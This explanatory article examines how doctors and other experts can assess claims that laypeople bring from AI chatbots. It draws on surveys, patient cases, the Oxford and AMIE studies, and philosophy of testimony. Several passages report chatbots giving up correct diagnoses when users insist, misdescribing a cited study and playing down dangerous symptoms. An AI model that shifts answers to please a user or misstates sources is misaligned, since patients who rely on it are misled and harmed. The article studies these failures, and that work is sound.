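# How experts should weigh claims that laypeople bring from AI research assistants

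## What happens when a layperson brings an AI answer to an expert

An *AI-sourced claim* is a statement that a layperson brings to an expert and that an AI system produced or helped to produce. For example, a patient tells her doctor that, according to a chatbot, her thyroid is failing, a tenant sends a lawyer an argument from ChatGPT, or a hobbyist sends a mathematician a proof written with AI. A *layperson* here means anyone without professional training in the field in question, so a heart surgeon is a layperson when talking to a roofer. The expert usually has a few minutes to decide what to do with the claim, and often hasn't seen the exchange that led to it. Most of the evidence on how experts handle these claims comes from medicine, where pollsters have surveyed both patients and doctors.

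Nadav Mendelson, a 37-year-old in Israel who trains in CrossFit, had severe pain in his ribs. According to הדר (2026), in *הרופא סירב לבדוק את מה שצ'אט GPT הציע*, a report on the news site ynet, staff at an urgent-care centre, his health-fund clinic and the emergency department at Ichilov Hospital in Tel Aviv all put the pain down to a muscle. Mendelson was also consulting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which kept recommending that doctors rule out a blood clot in the lung. One doctor refused to check. A doctor at another hospital, Rambam in Haifa, widened the work-up, which revealed the clot. A CT scan confirmed it, writes עודה (2026), in *AI הקדים את הרופאים*, a lawyer's column on when a miss like this amounts to negligence. A clot in the lung can kill, but it can also hurt much as a strained muscle does, so the first three opinions were not absurd.

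Mendelson had the pain but not the training to interpret it. ChatGPT had a great deal of medical knowledge, but its only information about Mendelson was what he typed. The doctors could examine him and order a scan. *信医生，还是信AI?* (上观新闻, 2026), by a survey team at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes AI as a "third voice" in the consulting room, belonging to neither doctor nor relative. The doctor normally hears this voice only through the patient and cannot question it directly.

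An expert can make two errors with such a claim. *Reflexive dismissal* is rejecting it because of where it came from, before checking whether it is true. *Credulity* is giving in to it because it is fluent or because the person insists. Both differ from getting the diagnosis wrong. A doctor who examines a man like Mendelson carefully, finds a tender muscle and few risk factors, and decides against the scan may be mistaken, but has not dismissed the claim reflexively. A doctor who refuses the scan because "it's only ChatGPT" has made that error even if the pain turns out to be muscular.

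Mendelson's story makes dismissing the AI's answer look like the greater danger, but another case about the same disease suggests that agreeing with it can be dangerous too. *הצ'אט המליץ לו להישאר בבית ולא לזוז* (גואטה, 2026) reports that a Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT played down his symptoms and told him to stay at home before a lung clot nearly killed him. If his account is accurate, a doctor who simply agreed with that advice would have left him in danger. Press cases are also a poor guide to how often each error occurs, since a chatbot that suggests a clot to someone with a pulled muscle does not make the news.

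### Terms of art

A *credibility deficit* occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than the evidence about the speaker warrants, as when a shop assistant doubts a teenager's honest account of how a phone broke. A *credibility excess* is more belief than the evidence warrants, as when people take investment advice from a man because he wears a good suit. *Testimonial injustice* is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a credibility deficit that comes from prejudice about the speaker's identity, as when a mechanic dismisses a woman's accurate description of an engine noise because she is a woman. A doctor who distrusts every chatbot answer equally does not commit testimonial injustice on that ground alone, but one who takes such answers seriously only from well-spoken patients may well do so.

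In philosophy, *testimony* is any case of telling someone something that they may come to believe on the teller's word, such as a passer-by giving directions to the station. An *epistemic authority* on a question is someone whose judgement on it is reliable enough, compared with yours, that you have reason to defer to it. Authority is limited to particular questions, so a dentist is an authority on your teeth but probably not on your boiler.

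The *prior* is the probability the expert gives a claim before counting the AI answer as evidence. With a smoke alarm, for example, the prior is the tiny chance that the house is on fire on a given evening, before anyone hears the alarm. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire and 5% of evenings without one, the ratio is 95 to 5, or 19. An alarm that sounds every evening has a ratio of 1, so hearing it gives no information about whether there is a fire. Similarly, if ChatGPT recommends ruling out a lung clot to nearly everyone with rib pain, the Rambam doctor learned little from the recommendation, even though it was right.

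A *standardised patient* is a trained actor or a scripted account that presents the same case to many doctors so that researchers can compare their responses.

### How common it is

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults online and by telephone between 24 February and 2 March 2026, in English and Spanish, and weighted the sample to match the national population. It found that 32% had sought information or advice about their health from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year, with a margin of error of 3 points. 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. By comparison, 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. Many search engines now put an AI summary on the results page, so the 32% probably understates how many people read AI answers about their health.

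Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. That is roughly 17% of all adults, and it is best read as an upper limit on the share who brought up an AI answer about their physical health at a visit, since some will not have mentioned the chatbot. In a second poll, 29% of the 2,480 adults KFF (2026) surveyed between 7 and 31 May said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

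The Chinese figures are much higher, partly because of who was sampled. The survey centre of the newspaper *China Youth Daily* and the online questionnaire platform Wenjuan surveyed 1,333 people in August 2026. 吴 (2026) reports in *身体不适问AI？* that 92.0% of respondents had used AI to look up an illness or get advice about seeking care, and 32.3% of all respondents had done so often. About 90% of respondents were born in 1980 or later, 68% lived in first- or second-tier cities and 2.6% lived in the countryside.

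The same survey is the source of the widely quoted figure that 69.7% of respondents take the AI's advice to their doctor of their own accord. 经济观察报's *先问AI再看医生* (2026), an article in a Chinese business weekly, infers from it that nearly seven in ten people who see a doctor bring an AI answer with them. The figure doesn't support that inference, because it is based on what young, mostly urban people on a questionnaire site say they do. It doesn't count visits, and the sample includes very few older people, who see doctors much more often.

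When the AI's advice and the doctor's diagnosis differ, 43.7% of surveyed patients weigh the two against each other and 41.2% trust the doctor completely, according to 吴 (2026), in *快看数据｜你怎么看AI问诊的结果*. In the same survey, 39.4% said they use AI to check a diagnosis or prescription that a doctor has already given them, so they may bring the AI's claim to a second appointment as an objection to what happened at the first.

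The Fudan survey recorded how often doctors met patients who had looked up health information with AI, which the three polls of the public do not show. It was small, covering 75 doctors, 93% of them from community health centres and three quarters of them general practitioners or family doctors. Of these doctors, 36% met such patients two to four times a month, 11% met two or three a week, and 24% met more than four a week. In total, about seven in ten met such patients at least twice a month.

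### From the printed web page to the AI answer

Since about 2000, medical researchers have written about the *internet-informed patient*, one who brings online information to a consultation, such as a printed page about migraine. They have also studied how doctors receive such patients. In Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, recalls that his first response to patients with Google results was "I'm the doctor, not you". Chatbots differ from these earlier online sources in several respects.

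A web page about lung clots is the same for every reader, so an expert can naturally ask someone who brings one why they think it applies to them. An AI answer already seems to apply, because the system has fitted it to the person's age, symptoms and test results. In the KFF poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as lab results or a doctor's notes. In July 2026 OpenAI widened access to a feature that links ChatGPT to medical records and data from wearable devices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. But the answer may fit the person less well than it seems to. In the Fudan survey, 81% of the doctors named lack of individualisation as a main risk of AI health advice. They worried most about advice that looks right but does not suit the particular patient, whose other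 illnesses, medicines or home circumstances were never mentioned in the chat.

The layperson also shapes the AI's answer through the conversation that produces it. 吴 describes a Shanghai man in his forties or fifties who photographed his red, swollen knee for a chatbot. It asked where the pain was, when it had started and whether he had injured himself, and gave him two movements to test at home. After several rounds it settled on a mild tendon strain and gave him a home-care plan and a list of warning signs. This is close to how a doctor takes a history, but every later step depended on what he chose to report and how. Yang Ye, a paediatrician in Beijing, notes in 经济参考报's *AI问诊渐热 催生医疗新考题* (2026) that parents tend, without meaning to, to type in the details that match their own guess and then take the reply as confirmation.

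The system can strengthen that loop through *sycophancy*, its tendency to move towards what its user already believes or wants. A printed page cannot do this, and the doctor can look it up and read what the patient read. A chatbot may answer the same question differently next time, and a man whom 吴 interviewed had found different chatbots reaching opposite conclusions from the same symptoms and test results.

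A reference page on muscle pain mostly describes the condition, while a chatbot's reply tends to recommend an action, such as ruling out a clot, staying at home or resting the knee, and to give reasons for it. Several doctors told 经济参考报 that patients now begin the visit by reading the AI's verdict aloud from their phones before describing any symptoms, so the doctor starts from a conclusion and has to work back to the complaint. Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, has had patients respond to a recommendation by saying they would go and ask AI. His reaction was "Then why are you here?" Others, he said, had used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication. A doctor who accepted that because the chatbot's case was well argued would be credulous.

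The remaining difference, and perhaps the hardest for experts to accept, is that the system may now be better than they are on some questions. A good web page could always contain more medical information than the doctor reading it had in mind, but laypeople had to apply it themselves and usually did so badly. Now the system does much of that work too. *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) reported that, as of August, AI excelled at diagnosis, while doctors were still better at weighing treatment options. The common complaint that chatbots send everyone for tests is also getting weaker. In October, גואטה (2026), in *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, reported a study by the Israeli health fund Clalit and Ben-Gurion University in which six language models recognised, in most of the scenarios, that the patient needed no test. The study did not examine how the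 models respond to a patient who insists. Dean Ariel, a family doctor at Clalit who does research on medical AI, says that the models have become much better at resisting pressure when they detect a possible danger, but that a user can still eventually change their answer.

Experts' opinions of these systems are sometimes out of date. In November 2026, 经济参考报 still cited a 2024 study of ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, to support its warnings about AI and sick children. A doctor whose opinion of chatbots dates from that model is judging a model the patient has probably not used for years.

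## Finding out how the AI answer was produced

A patient who says "ChatGPT thinks it's my thyroid" has told the doctor only how the conversation ended. The patient may have started by carefully describing six months of symptoms, or by asking a question that already mentioned the thyroid. The final answer can read the same in both cases, so it is worth a few minutes to find out what came before it.

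### Learning that a chatbot was involved

Experts often don't know that a layperson has consulted an AI. In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), Emily Kirkpatrick, a clinician who lectures on AI at Adelaide University, says she can remember only one patient who mentioned using AI unprompted, though people readily admit it when she asks. Her experience may not be typical, since most people in the *China Youth Daily* survey said they do raise it themselves.

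Interviews with cancer patients give a better idea of why people don't tell experts they have used AI. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, spoke to 20 adults at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey, who had been diagnosed within the past six months and had used a chatbot since. Some had told their doctors. Others hadn't, because they expected the doctor to reject or belittle them, or because they thought it would seem disrespectful of the doctor's expertise. They still took what they had learned into the consultation, but didn't say where it came from.

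Their fears had some basis. One man with stomach cancer showed his doctor what the AI had produced, and by his account the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said ChatGPT should do the check-up. Another patient's doctor reacted well and mentioned using such tools himself. The second doctor may be more typical, at least in using AI. Alemdar and colleagues cite a survey in which 77.5% of Turkish medical oncologists reported using language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in their work. They call it a "paradox of non-sharing" that patients hide their AI use from doctors, most of whom use AI too.

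When a patient hides that a claim came from a chatbot, the doctor loses the chance to correct what the chatbot said. For example, the doctor might answer an odd question about diet without learning that the chatbot gave the patient much more advice. One woman in the study learned that she had cancer by uploading her biopsy report to a chatbot, before she had made an appointment. A doctor who doesn't ask about chatbot use may prepare to break news that the patient already knows.

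The study can't show how often patients hide their chatbot use. The interviewer, an oncologist who treated some of the participants, recruited them by asking each patient face to face whether they had used a chatbot. Seven of the 27 said no and were excluded, and anyone determined to hide their use from an oncologist would probably have been among those seven.

Alemdar and colleagues propose asking everyone about AI use in routine language, perhaps with a standard question on the form that patients complete before a visit, so that nobody has to feel singled out. Kirkpatrick's wording is "Have you used AI to help support you in this?", which treats the chatbot as a reasonable thing to have tried. "You haven't been asking ChatGPT, have you?" will usually get a no, even from people who have.

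It probably helps to let the person describe the problem before asking about AI. A chatbot's questions can teach people which symptoms sound important, and after an hour of them a patient may say "pleuritic pain" instead of saying that it hurts to breathe in. The description they give before taking out their phone is likely to be closer to what they noticed.

### What to ask for

David Fraile-Navarro, who researches generative AI at Macquarie University in Sydney, asks people to "bring me the conversation." When people retell an AI's answer, they usually mix together what they observed, what they already believed, what they typed, what the system replied and what they concluded. With the conversation open, the expert and the layperson can separate these.

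Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote a short case for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* in which the five differ widely. Someone who takes hormonal contraception, which raises the risk of blood clots, has pain and swelling in one calf after a long ride. Their first message to the chatbot is "leg sore maybe pulled it". When the researchers sent that message to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, all three replies included care for a strained muscle before any question about clots.

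| What to establish | In the calf case | What the expert learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the person observed | One calf is swollen and hurts when walking, after a long ride | The evidence itself, which the expert can examine and which would count just as much without any AI |
| What they already believed | It's a pulled muscle | Which answer they were steering towards, perhaps without meaning to |
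| What they typed or uploaded | "leg sore maybe pulled it" | What information the system had, and what it lacked: here the swelling, the ride and the contraception |
| What the system replied | Rest, ice and painkillers | Whether the reply contained questions, alternatives or warnings, and whether the answer changed along the way |
| What they concluded | Massage the leg and go to work | What the expert has to respond to, and what the person may already have done |

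If a patient tells an AI system they think they have a strain and gives it no other information, the system's answer rests only on that guess. A doctor who hears only "the AI said it's a strain" might mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

The same separation works for a lawyer. A tenant may say that, according to ChatGPT, an eviction notice is invalid because the landlord gave too little time. The tenant may have uploaded the notice, or typed its date from memory and got it wrong. The lawyer needs to see the notice, then the tenant's message to ChatGPT, to check whether they agree.

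The expert should check whether the person answered the questions the AI asked. Hua and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to ChatGPT about vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The reply, from the GPT-5.5 Instant model, opened with advice on fluids and bland food, then listed danger signs, and only at the very end asked about major medical conditions. If the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting may be an emergency, but a patient who closed the app after the advice on food would never have mentioned the diabetes. A chat that stops just after a list of questions is therefore a warning sign, however sensible the reply looks.

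It also helps to ask which app the person used, whether they had the free or paid version, and when they used it. Alemdar and colleagues recorded the app but not the model version or subscription type, and they point out that both can materially change what a chatbot produces.

The person may have had more than one conversation with the AI. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks and found that they went back to the AI throughout an illness: to make sense of medical jargon, to prepare for appointments, to decide whether to accept a doctor's plan, and for comfort. The claim may have become more definite over several chats before it reaches the expert. Some of what those chats contain will be private, so it is better to let the person find the relevant part than to ask for their phone. But the expert should ask to see the actual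 messages, since a screenshot of the last answer leaves out almost everything in the table.

### What people leave out, and what they overlook

The best evidence on how much is lost between a person and a chatbot comes from a University of Oxford experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The experiment gave 1,298 UK adults one or two each of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a health service, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

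The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, who worked without the models, had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

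Some of the loss came from what participants told the models. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

The remaining errors arose after the models replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Roughly two-thirds of conversations contained a right answer, but about a third of participants reported one. This is a strong reason to read the reply rather than rely on the patient's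 account of it, since a patient who says "it told me migraine" may have received a reply that also listed a brain bleed.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Several people asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest other causes. One participant seems to have held symptoms back on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against them. An expert who read that chat without asking the participant about it would take the missing symptoms for carelessness.

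Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to work from a written case rather than their own symptoms. Someone with a real headache knows more about it and has more reason to continue the conversation. The models are also old by now, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. For both reasons, the 34.5% is a poor estimate of how people fare with a chatbot today. But the models already had enough medical knowledge in 2024. A model with more knowledge still can't use a symptom that the user leaves out, unless it prompts the user for it.

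No one appears to have repeated the experiment with real people and current models. The closest evidence is a simulation by Hua and colleagues, the study with the calf case. They ran four cases, all with vague or misleading opening messages, through models close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exceptions were the three runs of the case that opened with "chest hurt", where the replies began with emergency warnings. When the patient kept talking and mentioned a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep with symptoms that needed urgent care, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 runs.

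The study ran four cases only once per model, so it can't establish a rate, but it suggests that the problem comes partly from the models' instructions. When the researchers added a short prompt telling the models to ask a few urgent questions first, early home-care advice fell from 9 runs to none. The prompt also asked for a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, which appeared in 10 of 12 runs, compared with none without the prompt. An expert who has no time to read the transcript could ask the person to request such a summary from the AI, including what remains unknown. The summary will be quicker to read, but it may well omit how the person's own guesses shaped the answer.

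### What happens when the person insists

A chatbot can start with a reasonable answer and drop it because the user objects. In an October study, *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how often this form of sycophancy occurs in diagnosis. They took 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and published case reports, rewrote them in the first person, and gave them to nine models, which each returned a ranked list of five diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns. It added no symptoms or test results, so it gave no medical reason to change the list.

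The researchers varied how wrong the patient was. The patient might insist on the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented illness such as "Avernex syndrome". They also varied how the patient came across. One was anxious and had spent hours reading online, one was frightened of the diagnosis, one reported getting different answers from other AI systems, and one, whose doctors had dismissed them for years, was sure the disease was rare. Two control patients named no illness. One asked practical questions, and the other said only that something didn't feel right.

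Across the wrong beliefs, the patient's diagnosis became the model's leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative. Those averages include small open models that few patients use. Manoranjan and colleagues also tested the models then behind the free versions of the two most widely used assistants, which adopted the patient's diagnosis less often. When it was a close alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When it was an invented illness, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, while one open model, Gemma-3-27B, ranked the invented illness first half the time.

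The models often moved to some third diagnosis, so counting only the conversations in which they adopted the patient's own idea understates the effect. When the patient pressed a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. The figures rose to 63.3% and 48.4% when the patient only voiced unease, and were 20.2% and 7.8% when the patient asked practical questions instead. It is natural for a worried person to ask "Are you sure?", and they may not remember having typed it.

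The changes were mostly for the worse. On the exam cases, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the right diagnosis first 60.3% of the time before the patient argued for a close alternative and 48.9% afterwards. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 43.4% to 31.3%. So the expert should read what the person wrote just before the diagnosis changed. A new symptom there may justify the change. If there is only an objection, the earlier answer is probably a better indication of the model's assessment of the case. Even a single objection matters, since for eight of the nine models at least 70% of the changes came after the first.

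Patients who insist on a diagnosis are sometimes right. When the simulated patient pressed the correct diagnosis, the models moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 6.7% to 51.9% of conversations, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, and it also started out right more often than any other model. Eight of the nine models adopted a correct belief more readily than any wrong one, though the gap was small for two of the eight. An AI answer that changed to match the patient's view is therefore weaker evidence than one that reached the same view unprompted, but it is still some evidence.

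The model's own confidence is very weak evidence that its answer is correct. The nine models rated their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 in more than 95% of conversations, whether or not they later dropped it. A patient may still cite the AI's confidence as the reason for a decision, as one participant in the Oxford experiment did by saying that it "seemed pretty confident".

Of the four insistent patients, the one with the supposed rare disease persuaded the models most often, in 43.0% of conversations on average (9.3% for Claude Sonnet 5). It therefore helps to know whether the person told the chatbot that doctors had dismissed them before. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of which disease they have. Manoranjan and colleagues mention Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia who came to believe in 2025, through conversations with an AI, that he had a rare complication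 and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son went to two doctors who had written a study the AI cited. They contradicted the AI, which had misdescribed their study. Riley changed his mind too late for treatment to save him. His case is a reason to ask for the AI's sources as well as its conclusion.

Other people's opinions, if the user mentions them, can also affect an AI's answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations. In borderline cases, mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. A user might see "My husband thinks I'm overreacting" as background and could easily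 leave it out when retelling the chat to a doctor.

None of these percentages should be read as the rate at which real patients persuade a chatbot to agree with them. A model played the patients in the sycophancy study. These simulated patients wrote with more clinical detail than a layperson would, and some insisted on diagnoses like "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula". Manoranjan and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, stopped after three turns and tested only English. Bean and colleagues give a specific reason for caution about simulation. When they reran their own experiment with a model in place of each participant, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. The simulated participants also did well on different scenarios from the ones real people did well on. The direction of the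 effect, which appeared in all nine models, does carry over.

Both bodies of evidence suggest that a doctor with ten minutes can focus on the same few parts of a long chat. The person's first message shows what they left out and what they already suspected. The AI's first full answer comes before the person has done most of their pushing. The doctor can then skip to any point where the diagnosis changed, and read the last answer to see which possibilities the person passed over.

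### When the doctor receives the conversation first

Doctors at one clinic in Boston received the patient's chat with the AI before the patient arrived, so they did not have to reconstruct it. Patients with an urgent appointment for a single complaint, none of whom needed emergency care, had a text conversation up to five days beforehand with AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) described the design in March, and the study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

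In the calf case the replies came quickly, whereas AMIE first asks about the complaint. It chooses further questions according to what it suspects and what it still needs to know, then summarises its understanding so that the patient can correct it. It offers possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor only after that. In the study, a physician watched every chat live and talked to the patient straight afterwards to clear up errors. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary that included the possible diagnoses.

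Of 114 enrolled patients, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat on safety grounds, though they noted one made-up statement. The eventual diagnosis was among the first three suggestions from the chatbot, AMIE, in 75% of cases. In 44 cases the doctor read the transcript before the appointment and filled in a questionnaire, and in 33 of these the doctor found the transcript helpful for preparing. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* adds that in more than half of the 44 cases the doctors thought the transcript might have changed their approach. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer among the suggested diagnoses had made the patient anxious.

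The study shows that a clinic can get the full conversation to a doctor in time to be useful, and that most of the doctors who read it and answered were glad to have it. Without a comparison group, it can't show that they did better than they would have with a paper questionnaire or a call from a nurse. The clinicians also saw AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, which may explain some of the diagnostic agreement.

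The results also don't show that a chat a patient had alone at home is reliable. Every patient in Boston spoke to a physician immediately after the chat, and Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in the UK, said the study therefore doesn't show how safe the approach would be without that oversight. All the patients used a computer rather than a phone and had English as their main language, and the clinic excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Google's parent company funded the study.

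A later study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026), does have a comparison group. It offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's visit. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's circumstances, and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. However, every group had a chatbot, so the study compares structured AI conversations with loose ones. Participants answered the survey straight after the chat, before any doctor could judge whether they had arrived better prepared.

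## Whose authority stands behind the claim

Once the doctor has read the conversation, she knows what the patient typed and what the system replied, but she still has to decide whose word she would be taking if she believed the claim. The patient, the system and perhaps some researchers he has never met all contributed to "ChatGPT says it's my tablets", though it sounds like one statement from one source, and none of them is a good source for the whole claim.

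### The four parts of a claim

Suppose a man who takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, tells his family doctor, "My thighs have ached since I started the statin in March. ChatGPT told me statins do that, and it cited a big trial. So I ought to stop taking it." He has made an observation, reported an AI answer, pointed to a trial and drawn a conclusion about his own treatment.

The *first-hand observation* is that his thighs have ached since March. He is the best source for this because only he can feel the pain. He can still get details wrong. For example, if a chatbot asks whether the pain began after he started a new medicine, he may wrongly remember that it did.

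The *report of the AI answer* is the man's account of the reply. The Oxford experiment found that people often pass on only part of what a model suggested, so the transcript is a better source than his account. A doctor who can't see the transcript is taking his word for what the reply contained, which is a separate question from whether the reply was right.

For the *cited literature*, the best sources are the trial and the people who ran it. ChatGPT's summary is second-hand and the patient's is third-hand. The family doctor has no special authority until she has read the paper. Joe Riley's son learned what the study behind his father's fears had shown by asking two of the doctors who wrote it.

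The *inference to this case* is the step from a trial's results to what is causing the ache in this patient's thighs. The doctor is usually best placed to make it, because she can examine his legs, order a blood test and ask whether he has just joined a gym, though an AI system is more likely to rival her on this step than on any other part of the claim. Whether he should stop the statin also depends on how he weighs the ache against a higher risk of a heart attack, and only he can decide that.

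An expert can make either of the two errors by failing to separate these parts. A doctor who dismisses the claim because it came from ChatGPT also dismisses the ache, which the man felt himself. A doctor who sees that the man is honest about his legs may treat that honesty as evidence for the conclusion, which he got from ChatGPT.

The parts of a legal claim rest on different people's authority. A tenant knows when the eviction notice arrived, anyone can read the statute the chatbot cited, and a lawyer is better placed to judge whether it covers the tenancy. A judge can then overrule them all. In mathematics, by contrast, an expert who can follow every step of a proof that a hobbyist wrote with AI doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. The question of authority arises only when the expert can't check the claim herself or doesn't have time to.

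### Can an AI system give its word?

Most philosophers who have written about testimony would say that an AI can't testify. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, sums up the orthodox view that a source testifies only if it believes what it asserts, intends to pass it on and is a responsible agent. On this view, someone who learns a fact from a chatbot has consulted an instrument, much like someone reading a thermometer.

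Ori Freiman, a philosopher at McMaster University, thinks the comparison with instruments is incomplete because a thermometer gives a reading that someone must interpret, while a chatbot produces sentences that people come to believe much as they would believe a person. Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind the orthodox view.

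One condition for testimony is that the speaker must intend to tell us something. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls an automated platform announcement "fake testimony" for this reason, though she accepts that passengers can reasonably believe it. Another is that we must be able to criticise the speaker as a rational and responsible agent. When a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, but never the computer. The last is that the speaker must be someone who can betray our trust, whereas a bridge that collapses can only disappoint us.

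Freiman proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, without arguing that chatbots meet these demands. It covers statements that an AI system generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that reach the listener much as a person's statement would. If such a statement is true, the listener can gain knowledge from it. Responsibility for errors falls on the people and organisations behind the system, but Freiman leaves open how to divide it among so many.

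Sparrow and colleagues (2025) take a stricter line in *The Testimony Gap*. They borrow from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that people who assert something must answer for it. A machine can't do that, they argue, so its outputs can justify a belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. By contrast, *How is "AI testimony" possible?* sets out to defend, in the words of its subtitle, "technological testimony" in a "non-anthropocentric" way, without taking human speakers as the model.

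In a philosophy thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that a new category gives us a name for the output but no way to decide when to believe it. The category may also leave out cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who puts an essay question to several chatbots, picks one answer and hands it in. The professor realizes what the student did but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Because a human chose the text, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition.

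A patient is often in the position of Bell's student. He may have asked three chatbots and brought the answer he found most convincing, and he usually retells it in his own words. Even if a chatbot could testify to him, the doctor hears his testimony about what it said. She can fairly ask him whether the reply really contained that advice, because he vouches for his report of it. But he hasn't vouched for the medical advice itself, so asking him "And how would you know that?" demands a justification he never offered to give.

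Perhaps nobody in the room vouches for the medical part of the claim until the doctor repeats it as her own view. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient's scans arrive on her day off. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, which Matilda then tells the patient. Lackey accepts that the diagnosis is true and that Matilda knows it, but thinks she was wrong to assert it flatly. An expert who makes an assertion in her own field must be able to answer questions about it, Lackey argues, and Matilda knows nothing beyond the diagnosis.

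In Jennifer Lackey's "Assertion and Isolated Secondhand Knowledge," an oncologist named Matilda gives a patient a diagnosis solely because her colleague Nancy told her it was correct. A doctor who passes on a chatbot's diagnosis because the chatbot is usually right is in the same position, or a worse one, since Matilda can at least call Nancy. A patient who brings a chatbot's claim to a doctor isn't speaking as an expert, so he does nothing improper by bringing a claim he can't defend.

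The dispute over testimony matters less to whether the claim is true. We rely on thermometers even though they can't testify. But accountability is one of the ordinary reasons for believing people, who can lose a reputation or a licence if they mislead us. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes the same difficulty in research, where scientists depend on results they can't check themselves and trust colleagues who can be held to account for them. With an AI system that reason is missing or much weaker, so trust has to rest on evidence that the system is reliable.

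### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose there is good evidence that the AI assistant is reliable, perhaps more reliable than the expert. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when a person meets a judgement better than their own, the authority's belief should replace their other reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this *preemption*.

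In Zagzebski's account, someone has this authority for you if you judge, as carefully and honestly as you can, that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. She also allows a second ground, that the belief you take from them would better survive your own reflection. You then stop counting your old reasons, though you don't forget them. She compares this to a driver who accepts the law's authority and stops at a red light because it is red, without weighing the law against being late or the cost of a ticket.

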